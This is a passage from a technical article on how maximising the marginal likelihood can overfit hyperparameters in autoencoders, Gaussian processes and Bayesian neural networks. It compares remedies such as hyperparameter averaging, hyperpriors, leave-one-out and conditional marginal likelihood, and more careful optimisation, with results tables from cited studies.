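Every data point uses the same decoder, so it resembles the shared prior in the normal means problem. With 60,000 training images, the decoder's weights are fitted to 60,000 independent draws. The weights can overfit, but only in the way that any large network fitted by maximum likelihood can, and the likelihood of held-out images will show it.

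Dividing up one unit of probability protects much less against overfitting here, because images have many dimensions. For 784-pixel images with a fixed noise variance, a decoder could output the noise-free images or reproduce every training image exactly, noise included. Dividing the probability among 60,000 memorised images lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most $\log 60{,}000=11$ nats per image, while fitting the noise raises it by half a nat per pixel, or 392 nats per image. Han and colleagues' bound on the number of atoms is also weak in high dimensions. With 60,000 points, and taking the constant factor as 1, $(\log n/\log\log n)^d$ exceeds the number of points once $d$ reaches 8, so the bound no longer rules out one atom per point. Real autoencoders avoid memorisation mainly because of the decoder's limited flexibility and the way people train it.

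The marginal likelihood has no upper bound if the decoder also learns a separate noise variance for each setting of the hidden variables. Suppose there are 1,000 data points, each a single number. The decoder can set aside a region of the hidden space with probability 1/1000 and centre its output on the first data point there, with noise standard deviation $s$. This lowers the total log-likelihood of the other 999 points by about one nat. The density at the first point is at least $0.4/(1000\,s)$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. Memorising one point is enough to make the marginal likelihood unbounded, so having tens of thousands of other points doesn't prevent it.

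If all the data points share one noise variance, the same thing can happen only if the decoder passes through every one of them, which is much harder but still possible for a large network. A minimum noise variance rules out the infinite values in both cases.

### Mean functions and kernels learned across tasks

A Gaussian process is usually fitted to one data set, which is a single draw from its prior. If there are many related data sets, such as measurements of the same molecules in many biological tests, each is a separate draw, so a mean function fitted to all of them can no longer follow the noise in any one.

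The effect of the number of tasks can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose $T$ tasks each have outputs at the same $N$ inputs. The mean function can take any value at each input, so it has $N$ free hyperparameters. The shape of the covariance matrix is known, and only its scale is learned. The mean function that maximises the marginal likelihood is the average of the tasks' outputs. The learned variance is on average $1-1/T$ times the true variance, but a new task's outputs vary around the learned mean with $1+1/T$ times the true variance. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains an output from a new task before any of that task's data arrive, with enough inputs to make the learned variance stable.

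| Tasks | Learned variance, relative to the true one | Actual coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 95% |

These results don't depend on $N$. A mean function with 10,000 free values does as well as one with 100, because each value is estimated from $T$ tasks. With one task, the variance collapses to zero, as it does with a flexible network mean.

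Learning a kernel can require many tasks. If the covariance matrix at the $N$ inputs is entirely free, the covariance that maximises the marginal likelihood is the one observed across the tasks. When there are no more tasks than inputs, that matrix is singular and the marginal likelihood is unbounded. A kernel with a restricted form can be learned from far fewer tasks.

*Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* compares ways of training a deep kernel on this kind of data. Ordinary deep kernel learning fits all the hyperparameters to one task and can overfit it. *Deep kernel transfer* fits them to the average log marginal likelihood over many tasks, which avoids that problem but forces every task to share the same length-scales and noise level. The paper calls such assumptions strong and "often unrealistic", and says they can lead to underfitting.

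Its own method divides the hyperparameters according to how much data each can draw on. All tasks share the network's weights, but the method sets each task's length-scales and noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood on that task's few labelled points. Those few points therefore have to determine only a few numbers, as in the normal means problem with one shared mean and variance. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions of other points in each task after refitting that task's hyperparameters. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods on a range of molecular prediction tasks with few examples.

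### Prior precision in neural networks

In a Bayesian neural network, the usual hyperparameters are the *prior precisions*, the inverses of the weights' prior variances. A higher precision means stronger weight decay.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, learned a separate precision for each layer by maximising a Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood. They updated the precisions every few passes through the data during training. For a residual network (ResNet) that classifies images, they learned up to about 400 hyperparameters. Training took about twice as long, which would have been enough time for cross-validation to try only two settings.

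The table compares their results with those of networks whose precision came from cross-validation, except for the residual network. Its baseline used settings from an earlier paper, so its large gap in log-likelihood is weaker evidence about cross-validation.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, baseline (%) | Test accuracy, marginal likelihood (%) | Test log-likelihood, baseline | Test log-likelihood, marginal likelihood |
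|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.09 | 89.83 | −0.347 | −0.305 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.39 | 92.06 | −0.258 | −0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41 | 80.46 | −0.680 | −0.644 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.73 | 86.11 | −1.060 | −0.595 |

The method matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression problems. On the yacht data, one of the other two, its test log-likelihood was −5.89 with the most exact approximation and −1.48 with one that needed less compute, compared with −1.01 for the best cross-validated method. The poor result may therefore be due as much to the approximation as to overfitting.

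Four hundred hyperparameters are more than enough to overfit the marginal likelihood in the Gaussian process examples, but here each one sets the prior for a whole layer of weights, like one variance shared by a large block of effects. Giving every weight its own precision would be automatic relevance determination again, with little more than one estimate to inform each hyperparameter.

Immer and colleagues also used the marginal likelihood to rank about 40 trained networks of different architectures on each data set. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on FashionMNIST, where the marginal likelihood was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

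The negative correlations that Lotfi and colleagues found came from a similar comparison of 25 convolutional and residual networks, and they depended heavily on the prior precision. When the precision was fixed at 100, the approximate marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy. The correlation was negative at 0.1 and more strongly negative at 0.001, although the precision had little effect on the networks' accuracy.

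The Laplace formula explains the change of sign. Each weight adds a penalty of about $\tfrac12\log(1+c/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the precision and $c$ is how sharply the training loss curves in the direction of that weight. For a weight with $c=1$, the penalty is 0.005 nats at a precision of 100, 1.2 nats at 0.1 and 3.5 nats at 0.001. For a network with 100,000 more such weights, the total penalty would be larger by about 500 nats at a precision of 100 and 350,000 nats at 0.001. Larger networks were often more accurate, so at a low precision the marginal likelihood ranks the networks in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy.

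Learning the precision removes much of this problem, because the optimiser chooses high values. Learning a single precision for the whole network made the correlation positive across all 25 networks, though not among the convolutional ones alone. Learning one precision per layer, as Immer and colleagues did, worked better. Lotfi and colleagues therefore agree with them about that setting, but not about how far to trust the marginal likelihood. Immer and colleagues wrote that to choose between two trained models, one only needs to pick the one with the higher marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this does not hold in general, because the marginal likelihood can rank the same 25 networks in opposite orders depending on a hyperparameter that barely affects their accuracy.

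## Ways to prevent the overfitting and what each one repairs

An analyst with one small data set can't share hyperparameters across many tasks. The remaining options are to average over the hyperparameters, penalise or fix some of them, score them on held-out points, or maximise the marginal likelihood more carefully. Each option addresses a different failure. The hardest test case is a Gaussian process fitted to 50 points, with a neural network of 2,701 weights as its mean function.

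### Averaging over the hyperparameters

A fully Bayesian treatment gives the hyperparameters a prior of their own, called a *hyperprior*, and averages over them too:

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid h)\,p(h)\,dh .$$

The integral of $p(D\mid h)$ over the hyperprior has the same form as the marginal likelihood, with $h$ in place of $w$, so MacKay's approximation also applies. The integral is roughly the best value of $p(D\mid h)$ times the ratio of the posterior width over $h$ to the hyperprior width. That ratio is a second Occam factor, which penalizes adjusting the prior to fit the data and which type-II maximum likelihood leaves out.

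In the ten-observation example, maximising over the prior's mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ gave a point mass at 0.5, a log marginal likelihood of 0 and no uncertainty. Giving $\mu$ a standard normal hyperprior and averaging over it lowers the log marginal likelihood at $s^2=0$ to −1.31. The second Occam factor accounts for −1.20 of this, because the data shrink the variance of $\mu$ to 1/11 of its prior value, and the rest comes from 0.5 being slightly off the hyperprior's centre. The best $s^2$ is still zero, but this is now harmless because the uncertainty about $\mu$ gives $u$ a posterior variance of 0.09, close to the correct 0.10.

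Averaging over the weights also stops the variances from collapsing when the mean function is a neural network. If the network can pass through all 50 points, halving the signal and noise standard deviations makes the peak of the likelihood $2^{50}$ times higher, but the share of weight settings that fit closely enough to come near that peak falls by about the same factor. The average likelihood therefore tends to a finite limit, the prior probability density of the network's outputs at the observed targets. Predictions come from many networks whose outputs match at the training points and differ elsewhere, so the bands widen away from the data. This extends the exact result for a mean function that is linear in its weights.

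Ober and colleagues tested full averaging on deep kernels, whose network weights act through the covariance matrix. On the one-input problem with 200 points, they sampled the weights and the kernel's other hyperparameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to move quickly between probable settings. The jagged curve and the wild extrapolation disappeared. Outside the range of the data, the error bars were wider than those of an ordinary squared exponential kernel. They found no overfitting on a smaller subset of the data either.

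Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the whole data set, so it is too slow for large image collections. For those, the experiments used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary minibatch training steps and treats the resulting weights as approximate posterior samples. The table compares this with a deep kernel that has a single set of weights, fitted from a pretrained network with a batch size of 100.

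| Task and measure | Network, fitted | Deep kernel, fitted | Network, sampled | Deep kernel, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, test error | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| UTKFace, test log-likelihood | −48.73 | −4.74 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, test log-likelihood | −2.05 | −1.13 | −1.89 | −1.11 |

Sampling greatly improved age prediction from faces, but it helped the plain network just as much, so most of that gain has little to do with the Gaussian process. On CIFAR-10 the deep kernel still outperformed the plain network, but sampling barely improved on fine-tuning. The samplers also used minibatches, whose noise already reduces overfitting in deep kernels. The one-input problem is therefore clearer evidence that averaging prevents the overfitting, although it is a single small example.

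### What averaging costs with an ordinary kernel

Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, compared maximising with sampling for sparse Gaussian processes that used 100 points to stand in for the data and ordinary kernels with one length-scale per input. Earlier methods had to sample the function values at those points along with the hyperparameters. Lalchand and colleagues derived the best distribution for the function values in closed form, so they only had to sample the hyperparameters. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out data, averaged over ten splits, and the training time.

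| Data set | Points | Error, sparse, maximised | Error, sparse, sampled | Error, exact, sampled | Seconds, sparse, maximised | Seconds, sparse, sampled | Seconds, exact, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.412 | 0.387 | 0.353 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Boston | 506 | 3.291 | 3.286 | 3.049 | 22 | 29 | 78 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.477 | 0.469 | 0.441 | 30 | 62 | 326 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 5.459 | 5.402 | 4.864 | 33 | 54 | 977 |
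| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.640 | 40 | 61 | 1,426 |

Sampling the sparse model's hyperparameters took at most about twice as long as maximising them. Sampling gave lower error on all five data sets, but never by more than the standard error. The kernels had 8 to 15 hyperparameters, with at least 30 observations per hyperparameter, so there was little overfitting to remove. The exact process did better on four of the five data sets, but there was no exact process with maximised hyperparameters to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the gain came from sampling or from dropping the sparse approximation.

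Squared error also doesn't measure the main benefit of averaging, which is wider error bars. Lalchand and colleagues show this on a one-input example with a gap in the middle of the data. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave a short length-scale and low noise. Sampling the hyperparameters instead lowered the root mean squared error from 0.580 to 0.537 and raised the average log-likelihood of a test point from −0.214 to −0.065.

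Sampling can itself go wrong, because very different combinations of signal variance and length-scale can have almost the same marginal likelihood, which leaves long flat ridges where a sampler gets stuck. Lalchand and colleagues say that more informative hyperpriors usually help at least in part, so the choice of hyperprior affects how well the sampler works as well as the result.

### Where the hierarchy should stop

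A hyperprior has its own settings, and an analyst could put priors on those too, and so on indefinitely. In the ten-observation example, the setting is the standard deviation of the hyperprior on $\mu$. Raising it from 1 to 10, with $s^2$ at zero, moves the posterior mean of $u$ from 0.45 to 0.50 and its standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.32. The setting therefore has little effect on the posterior of $u$, as long as the hyperprior is broad. An analyst who doesn't want to choose the value can maximise the marginal likelihood over it, which gives a variance of 0.15 and brings back the first version of the example, with a prior centred on zero and a single learned width.

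MacKay's conditions suggest that it is reasonable to switch from averaging to maximising at the level where only a few quantities remain and the data determine them well. For the network mean, that means averaging over the 2,701 weights and maximising over the few numbers that set their prior variances, perhaps one per layer. These variances still matter far from the data, where the width of the bands depends mostly on the prior.

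More averaging isn't always better in practice. Lalchand and colleagues also sampled the positions of the 100 stand-in points, which are part of the approximation, not the prior, and the error was higher on all five data sets than when they optimised the positions.

### Penalties with a single best value

A faster option is to keep the hyperprior but maximise $\log p(D\mid h)+\log p(h)$ instead of averaging over $h$. This adds almost nothing to the training time.

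A hyperprior works well when the marginal likelihood only mildly favours an extreme value. If two noise-free outputs are equal, the best length-scale is infinite, but the log marginal likelihood rises only as $\log\ell$. If the inputs are one unit apart, a standard normal hyperprior on $\log\ell$ brings the best length-scale down to about 2.6.

The same hyperprior fails with the network mean. Once the network passes through all $N$ points, scaling the signal and noise standard deviations by a common factor $\sigma$ adds $-N\log\sigma$ to the log marginal likelihood. With a normal hyperprior of standard deviation $v$ on $\log\sigma$, centred on zero, the quantity to maximise is

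$$-N\log\sigma-\frac{(\log\sigma)^2}{2v^2},$$

which is highest at $\log\sigma=-Nv^2$. For 50 points and $v=1$, the best $\sigma$ is $e^{-50}$. Keeping $\sigma$ above one half would take a $v$ of about 0.12, so the analyst would have to know the right scale to within about 12% beforehand. A penalty on the weights doesn't help much either, since its value at a setting that fits every point is finite, while the gain from shrinking $\sigma$ is not.

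Cawley and Talbot (2007) added a penalty to the leave-one-out cross-validation criterion that corresponds to a prior over the hyperparameters. They integrated out the strength of the penalty analytically so that it would not need tuning, and reported a clear benefit across thirteen benchmark data sets. The penalty suits the problem they had found, overfitting when ten or twenty length-scales are fitted to a few hundred points. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews related proposals, including choosing by a bound on the error and combining several models instead of picking one.

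### Fixing some hyperparameters

Some analysts leave the most troublesome hyperparameters out of the optimisation. *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for estimating how a treatment affects an outcome when something unobserved influences both. The method uses an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the treatment but not to the unobserved influence. The first stage estimates how the treatment depends on the instrument, and the second uses the result to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome.

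When they maximised the marginal likelihood over all the hyperparameters, the instrument's length-scale often went to an extreme, such as zero, and predictions were poor. Their formulas suggest why. With a length-scale of zero, every value of the instrument is treated as unrelated to every other, so the first stage reproduces each observed treatment, up to a constant factor. The second stage is then an ordinary regression of outcome on treatment, which the unobserved influence distorts. This collapse need not be overfitting, because that regression may still predict new outcomes well. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts outcomes, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to estimate the causal effect.

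They fixed the instrument's length-scale by a standard rule based on the median distance between inputs, set the first stage's regularisation to a small constant, and learned the other hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. An existing kernel method gives an estimate of the same form but splits the data and uses fixed length-scales. With 1,000 observations, the new method's mean squared error was 0.050 on a sine-shaped effect, against 0.210 for the existing method, and 0.028 against 0.474 on simulated airline demand. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth at least 96% of the time with 200 observations, so fixing two hyperparameters did not make it overconfident.

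When the mean function is a neural network, training the network on other data and then fixing it, as Boltz and colleagues did, is safer than fixing the kernel. An analyst without other data could train the network on 25 of the 50 points and use the remaining 25 to fit the variances and compute the posterior. The residuals on the remaining 25 would show how wrong the network is. The posterior must leave out the first 25 because the network was fitted to them, and their small residuals would make it look more accurate than it is.

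### Marginal likelihood as a sum of cross-validation scores

Another family of remedies replaces the marginal likelihood with a score on held-out points. The two are more closely related than they look. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019), Fong and Holmes hold out $p$ of the $n$ observations, compute the average log probability of a held-out observation given the other $n-p$, and average this over every possible choice of the $p$ observations. Call the result $S(p)$. Then, for a model that doesn't depend on the order of the data,

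$$\log p(D\mid h)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S(p).$$

This follows from writing the marginal likelihood as a product of one-step-ahead predictions. The product is the same for any ordering of the data, so averaging its logarithm over all orderings leaves the value unchanged. After averaging, the term for predicting an observation from the $n-p$ before it equals $S(p)$.

With 100 observations, the log marginal likelihood is therefore the leave-one-out score plus the leave-two-out score, and so on up to the score for predicting every observation from the prior alone. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to consider validation sets as large as the whole data set. Half of the scores come from models fitted to fewer than 50 observations, which is why a broad prior lowers the marginal likelihood so much even when the final predictions are good. Fong and Holmes recommend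 dropping the scores of models fitted to too little data, for instance less than 10% or 50% of the observations. They found that this helped most when the prior was vague or the model was wrong.

Like the running score, the identity assumes a fixed $h$, so it does not protect against overfitting when $h$ has been tuned on all the data.

### Leave-one-out scores

For a Gaussian process, the leave-one-out score doesn't require refitting the model $n$ times. If the hyperparameters stay fixed, the error in predicting observation $i$ from all the others, and the variance of that prediction, are

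$$\frac{[K_y^{-1}r]_i}{[K_y^{-1}]_{ii}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{[K_y^{-1}]_{ii}} .$$

An optimiser can maximise the sum of the leave-one-out log probabilities directly. With a network mean, this leads to the same collapse as maximising the marginal likelihood, because the network is still trained on the points left out of the Gaussian process. If the network fits every point, all the residuals $r$ are zero, so all the leave-one-out errors are zero too. Each time the residuals halve and the variances adjust, the score rises by $N\log2$, as the marginal likelihood does.

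Retraining the network without each held-out group would be a real test, but it would be slow. It is best suited to making a small number of decisions, such as when to stop training, as Iwata and Ghahramani did with their validation points. By the earlier PAC-Bayes argument, choosing among 20 stopping times adds a penalty of only $\log 20$, about 3 nats.

Held-out scores are easier to justify when the kernel has few hyperparameters but the wrong form. *Model Selection for Gaussian Process Regression by Approximation Set Coding* (2016) notes that cross-validation can sometimes resist this kind of error better than the marginal likelihood, but may vary more from sample to sample. *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation* (2021) found that choosing hyperparameters by the leave-one-out version of a scoring rule did not guarantee the best predictions, even by that same rule.

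### The conditional marginal likelihood

The *conditional marginal likelihood* is the probability of the later part of the data given the earlier part. In logarithms, it is the running score without its first $m-1$ terms:

$$\log p(D_m,\dots,D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1},h)=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},h).$$

Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It repairs the ranking in the Fourier example, and it is easier to estimate by sampling than the full marginal likelihood, because parameters drawn from a neural network's prior almost never fit the data, whereas parameters drawn from the posterior given the first $m-1$ points often do.

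They expected the benefit to be greatest on small data sets, because with more data the ordinary marginal likelihood also selects reasonable hyperparameters. In their experiments, the conditional marginal likelihood gave particularly promising results for training deep kernels, including when they transferred a kernel to new tasks with only a few examples. The method is practical for deep kernels because gradients can adjust thousands of weights at once, which a grid search over validation scores can't do.

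They expect the criterion to fix every problem they describe except overfitting, since an optimiser that maximises it is "still fitting to withheld points". This can be serious with the network mean. If the criterion scores the last ten of the 50 points given the first 40, each halving of the errors on those ten raises it by 6.9 nats, again without limit. The network now has to match ten targets instead of 50, so overfitting may be easier than before.

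### Whether it differs from a validation loss

The blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* argues that the conditional marginal likelihood is so close to cross-validation that it is hard to see what it adds. For large neural networks, both are computed by sampling networks from an approximate posterior given, say, 80% of the data. The conditional marginal likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the held-out points under each network, then averages over the networks. The validation loss averages over the networks for each held-out point, then combines the points. If the networks make nearly the same predictions, the order doesn't matter and the two numbers agree.

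The post gives some evidence that this happened in the work it criticises. Its author found that the code for the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers had computed the validation loss by mistake. After the correction, the values for the convolutional networks almost matched an ordinary validation loss in the post's overlay of the two plots. The mistaken version had also predicted test accuracy better than the corrected one.

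Lotfi and colleagues replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, and that they computed the conditional marginal likelihood exactly in most of their experiments, including those with deep kernels. They also said that they had proposed a small change to improve the marginal likelihood, not a replacement for cross-validation. In their corrected comparison, the conditional marginal likelihood predicted test accuracy better than a validation loss did. The post objects that this validation loss used a single network, without averaging over the posterior. Both sides can be right. The case for the conditional marginal likelihood over a plain validation loss is weak for large classifiers with a rough approximate posterior, but for Gaussian processes it is exact, has a gradient and accounts for the correlations between held-out points.

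Every criterion could fail in the post's small linear regression, which has 64 features, up to 500 training points and three settings of the prior and noise variances, all wrong to some degree. The full marginal likelihood did not select the model that predicted best. The conditional version, with half the data held back, selected it only after about four-fifths of the data had arrived, and its choice depended on how many points it held back. The post concludes that no single criterion suits every purpose.

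### Maximising more carefully

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, keep the marginal likelihood and improve the search for its maximum. They argue that the surface often has many local peaks and flat regions, and that a poor estimate of the noise variance does particular damage. They make these changes:

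- The optimiser works with the logarithms of the signal variance and the inverse squared length-scales, which gives it larger gradients to follow.
- A smooth function keeps these values within fixed bounds, so the matrix calculations stay stable.
- The search starts from 16 points spread evenly over the space of hyperparameters and keeps the result with the highest marginal likelihood.

Their study covers 3,170 simulations. The regression problems are mostly standard test functions with 4 to 80 inputs, two noise levels, and either 5 or 20 training points per input. Each experiment has ten repetitions and 5,000 test points. They compare their method with the default settings of GPyTorch, a widely used Gaussian process library, with the same model trained on the leave-one-out score, and with TabPFN, a transformer already trained on many different synthetic data sets, so it can make predictions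 for a new data set without further training.

The table gives the median relative error on some of the low-noise problems. A value of 1 means the model does no better than predicting the average.

| Test function | Inputs | Training points | Careful maximisation | GPyTorch defaults | Leave-one-out score | TabPFN 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole | 8 | 40 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
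| Griewank | 20 | 400 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.212 |
| Zakharov | 20 | 400 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.284 | 0.122 |
| Ackley | 40 | 800 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.209 | 0.291 |
| Dixon-Price | 40 | 800 | 0.382 | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0.310 |
| Rosenbrock | 80 | 1,600 | 0.450 | 1.000 | 2.460 | 0.336 |

With 40 or more inputs, the default settings produced a model that had learned only the average, while carefully maximising the same criterion gave useful predictions. The Gaussian processes and TabPFN 2.5 performed similarly overall. Johnson and colleagues also used both to search for the optimum of a function, and the Gaussian process beat TabPFN on every problem except Zakharov.

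Careful maximisation had the lower median error in 21 of the 36 combinations of problem, size and noise level, the leave-one-out score did in 14, and one was a tie. The amount of data explains much of the pattern. Careful maximisation had the lower error in 14 of the 18 combinations with 5 points per input, but the leave-one-out score did in 10 of the 18 with 20 points per input. This would make sense if the leave-one-out score varies more from sample to sample. The leave-one-out score also tended to give error bars that were too narrow on the small data sets. On Borehole with 40 points and high noise, its 95% intervals had a quality score of 5.30, against 0.65 for careful maximisation (lower is better). Training on the leave-one-out score also usually took longer.

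These results are about poor optima rather than overfitting. Among the Gaussian processes trained on the marginal likelihood in the regression tests, the one with the highest marginal likelihood also had the best test performance, or came very close, whereas overfitting would have reversed that order. The test functions also favour the method. Many of them depend on every input, so a separate length-scale for each is useful, whereas many of the inputs in Cawley and Talbot's benchmarks may have been irrelevant.

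The results were less reassuring for classification, where the kernel with the best training value also did best on test data in only one of four data sets. Johnson and colleagues advise against choosing a kernel on that value alone. They had converted the class labels to continuous targets to keep the calculation exact, and that conversion may explain some of the mismatch.

A better optimiser would not help the network mean, because the highest peak of the marginal likelihood is the overfitted one, and a better search would reach it sooner. The bounds would not prevent the overfitting either, because they let the signal variance fall to $10^{-5}$. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the signal standard deviation could shrink to about 0.003.

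Johnson and colleagues suggest learning hyperpriors from a large collection of synthetic tasks, as TabPFN's training does in effect. Each task would be a separate draw from which to learn the hyperprior that the fully Bayesian treatment needs.

### Which remedy repairs which failure

The second column covers flexible kernels and many length-scales. The third covers cases like the Fourier example, where a wide prior lowers a model's marginal likelihood even though the model predicts well after training.

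| Remedy | Too many hyperparameters for the data | Prior too broad | Poor local optimum | Network mean fitted to 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over hyperparameters | Yes, given a sensible hyperprior | Only if the prior's width is among them | Often, if the sampler reaches every peak | Yes in theory; the tests so far are on kernels |
| Hyperprior with a single best value | Yes for a few length-scales, no for thousands of weights | No | Sometimes | No |
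| Fixing some hyperparameters | Yes, for the fixed ones | No | Sometimes | Only if the network learned from other data |
| Maximising the leave-one-out score | No, and often worse on small data sets | Yes | No | No |
| Maximising the conditional marginal likelihood | Partly; it helped deep kernels but can overfit | Yes | No | No |
| Validation data for a few decisions | Yes, for those decisions | Yes | It can reveal one | Partly, through early stopping |
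| More careful maximisation | No | No | Yes | No, and it may speed up the collapse |
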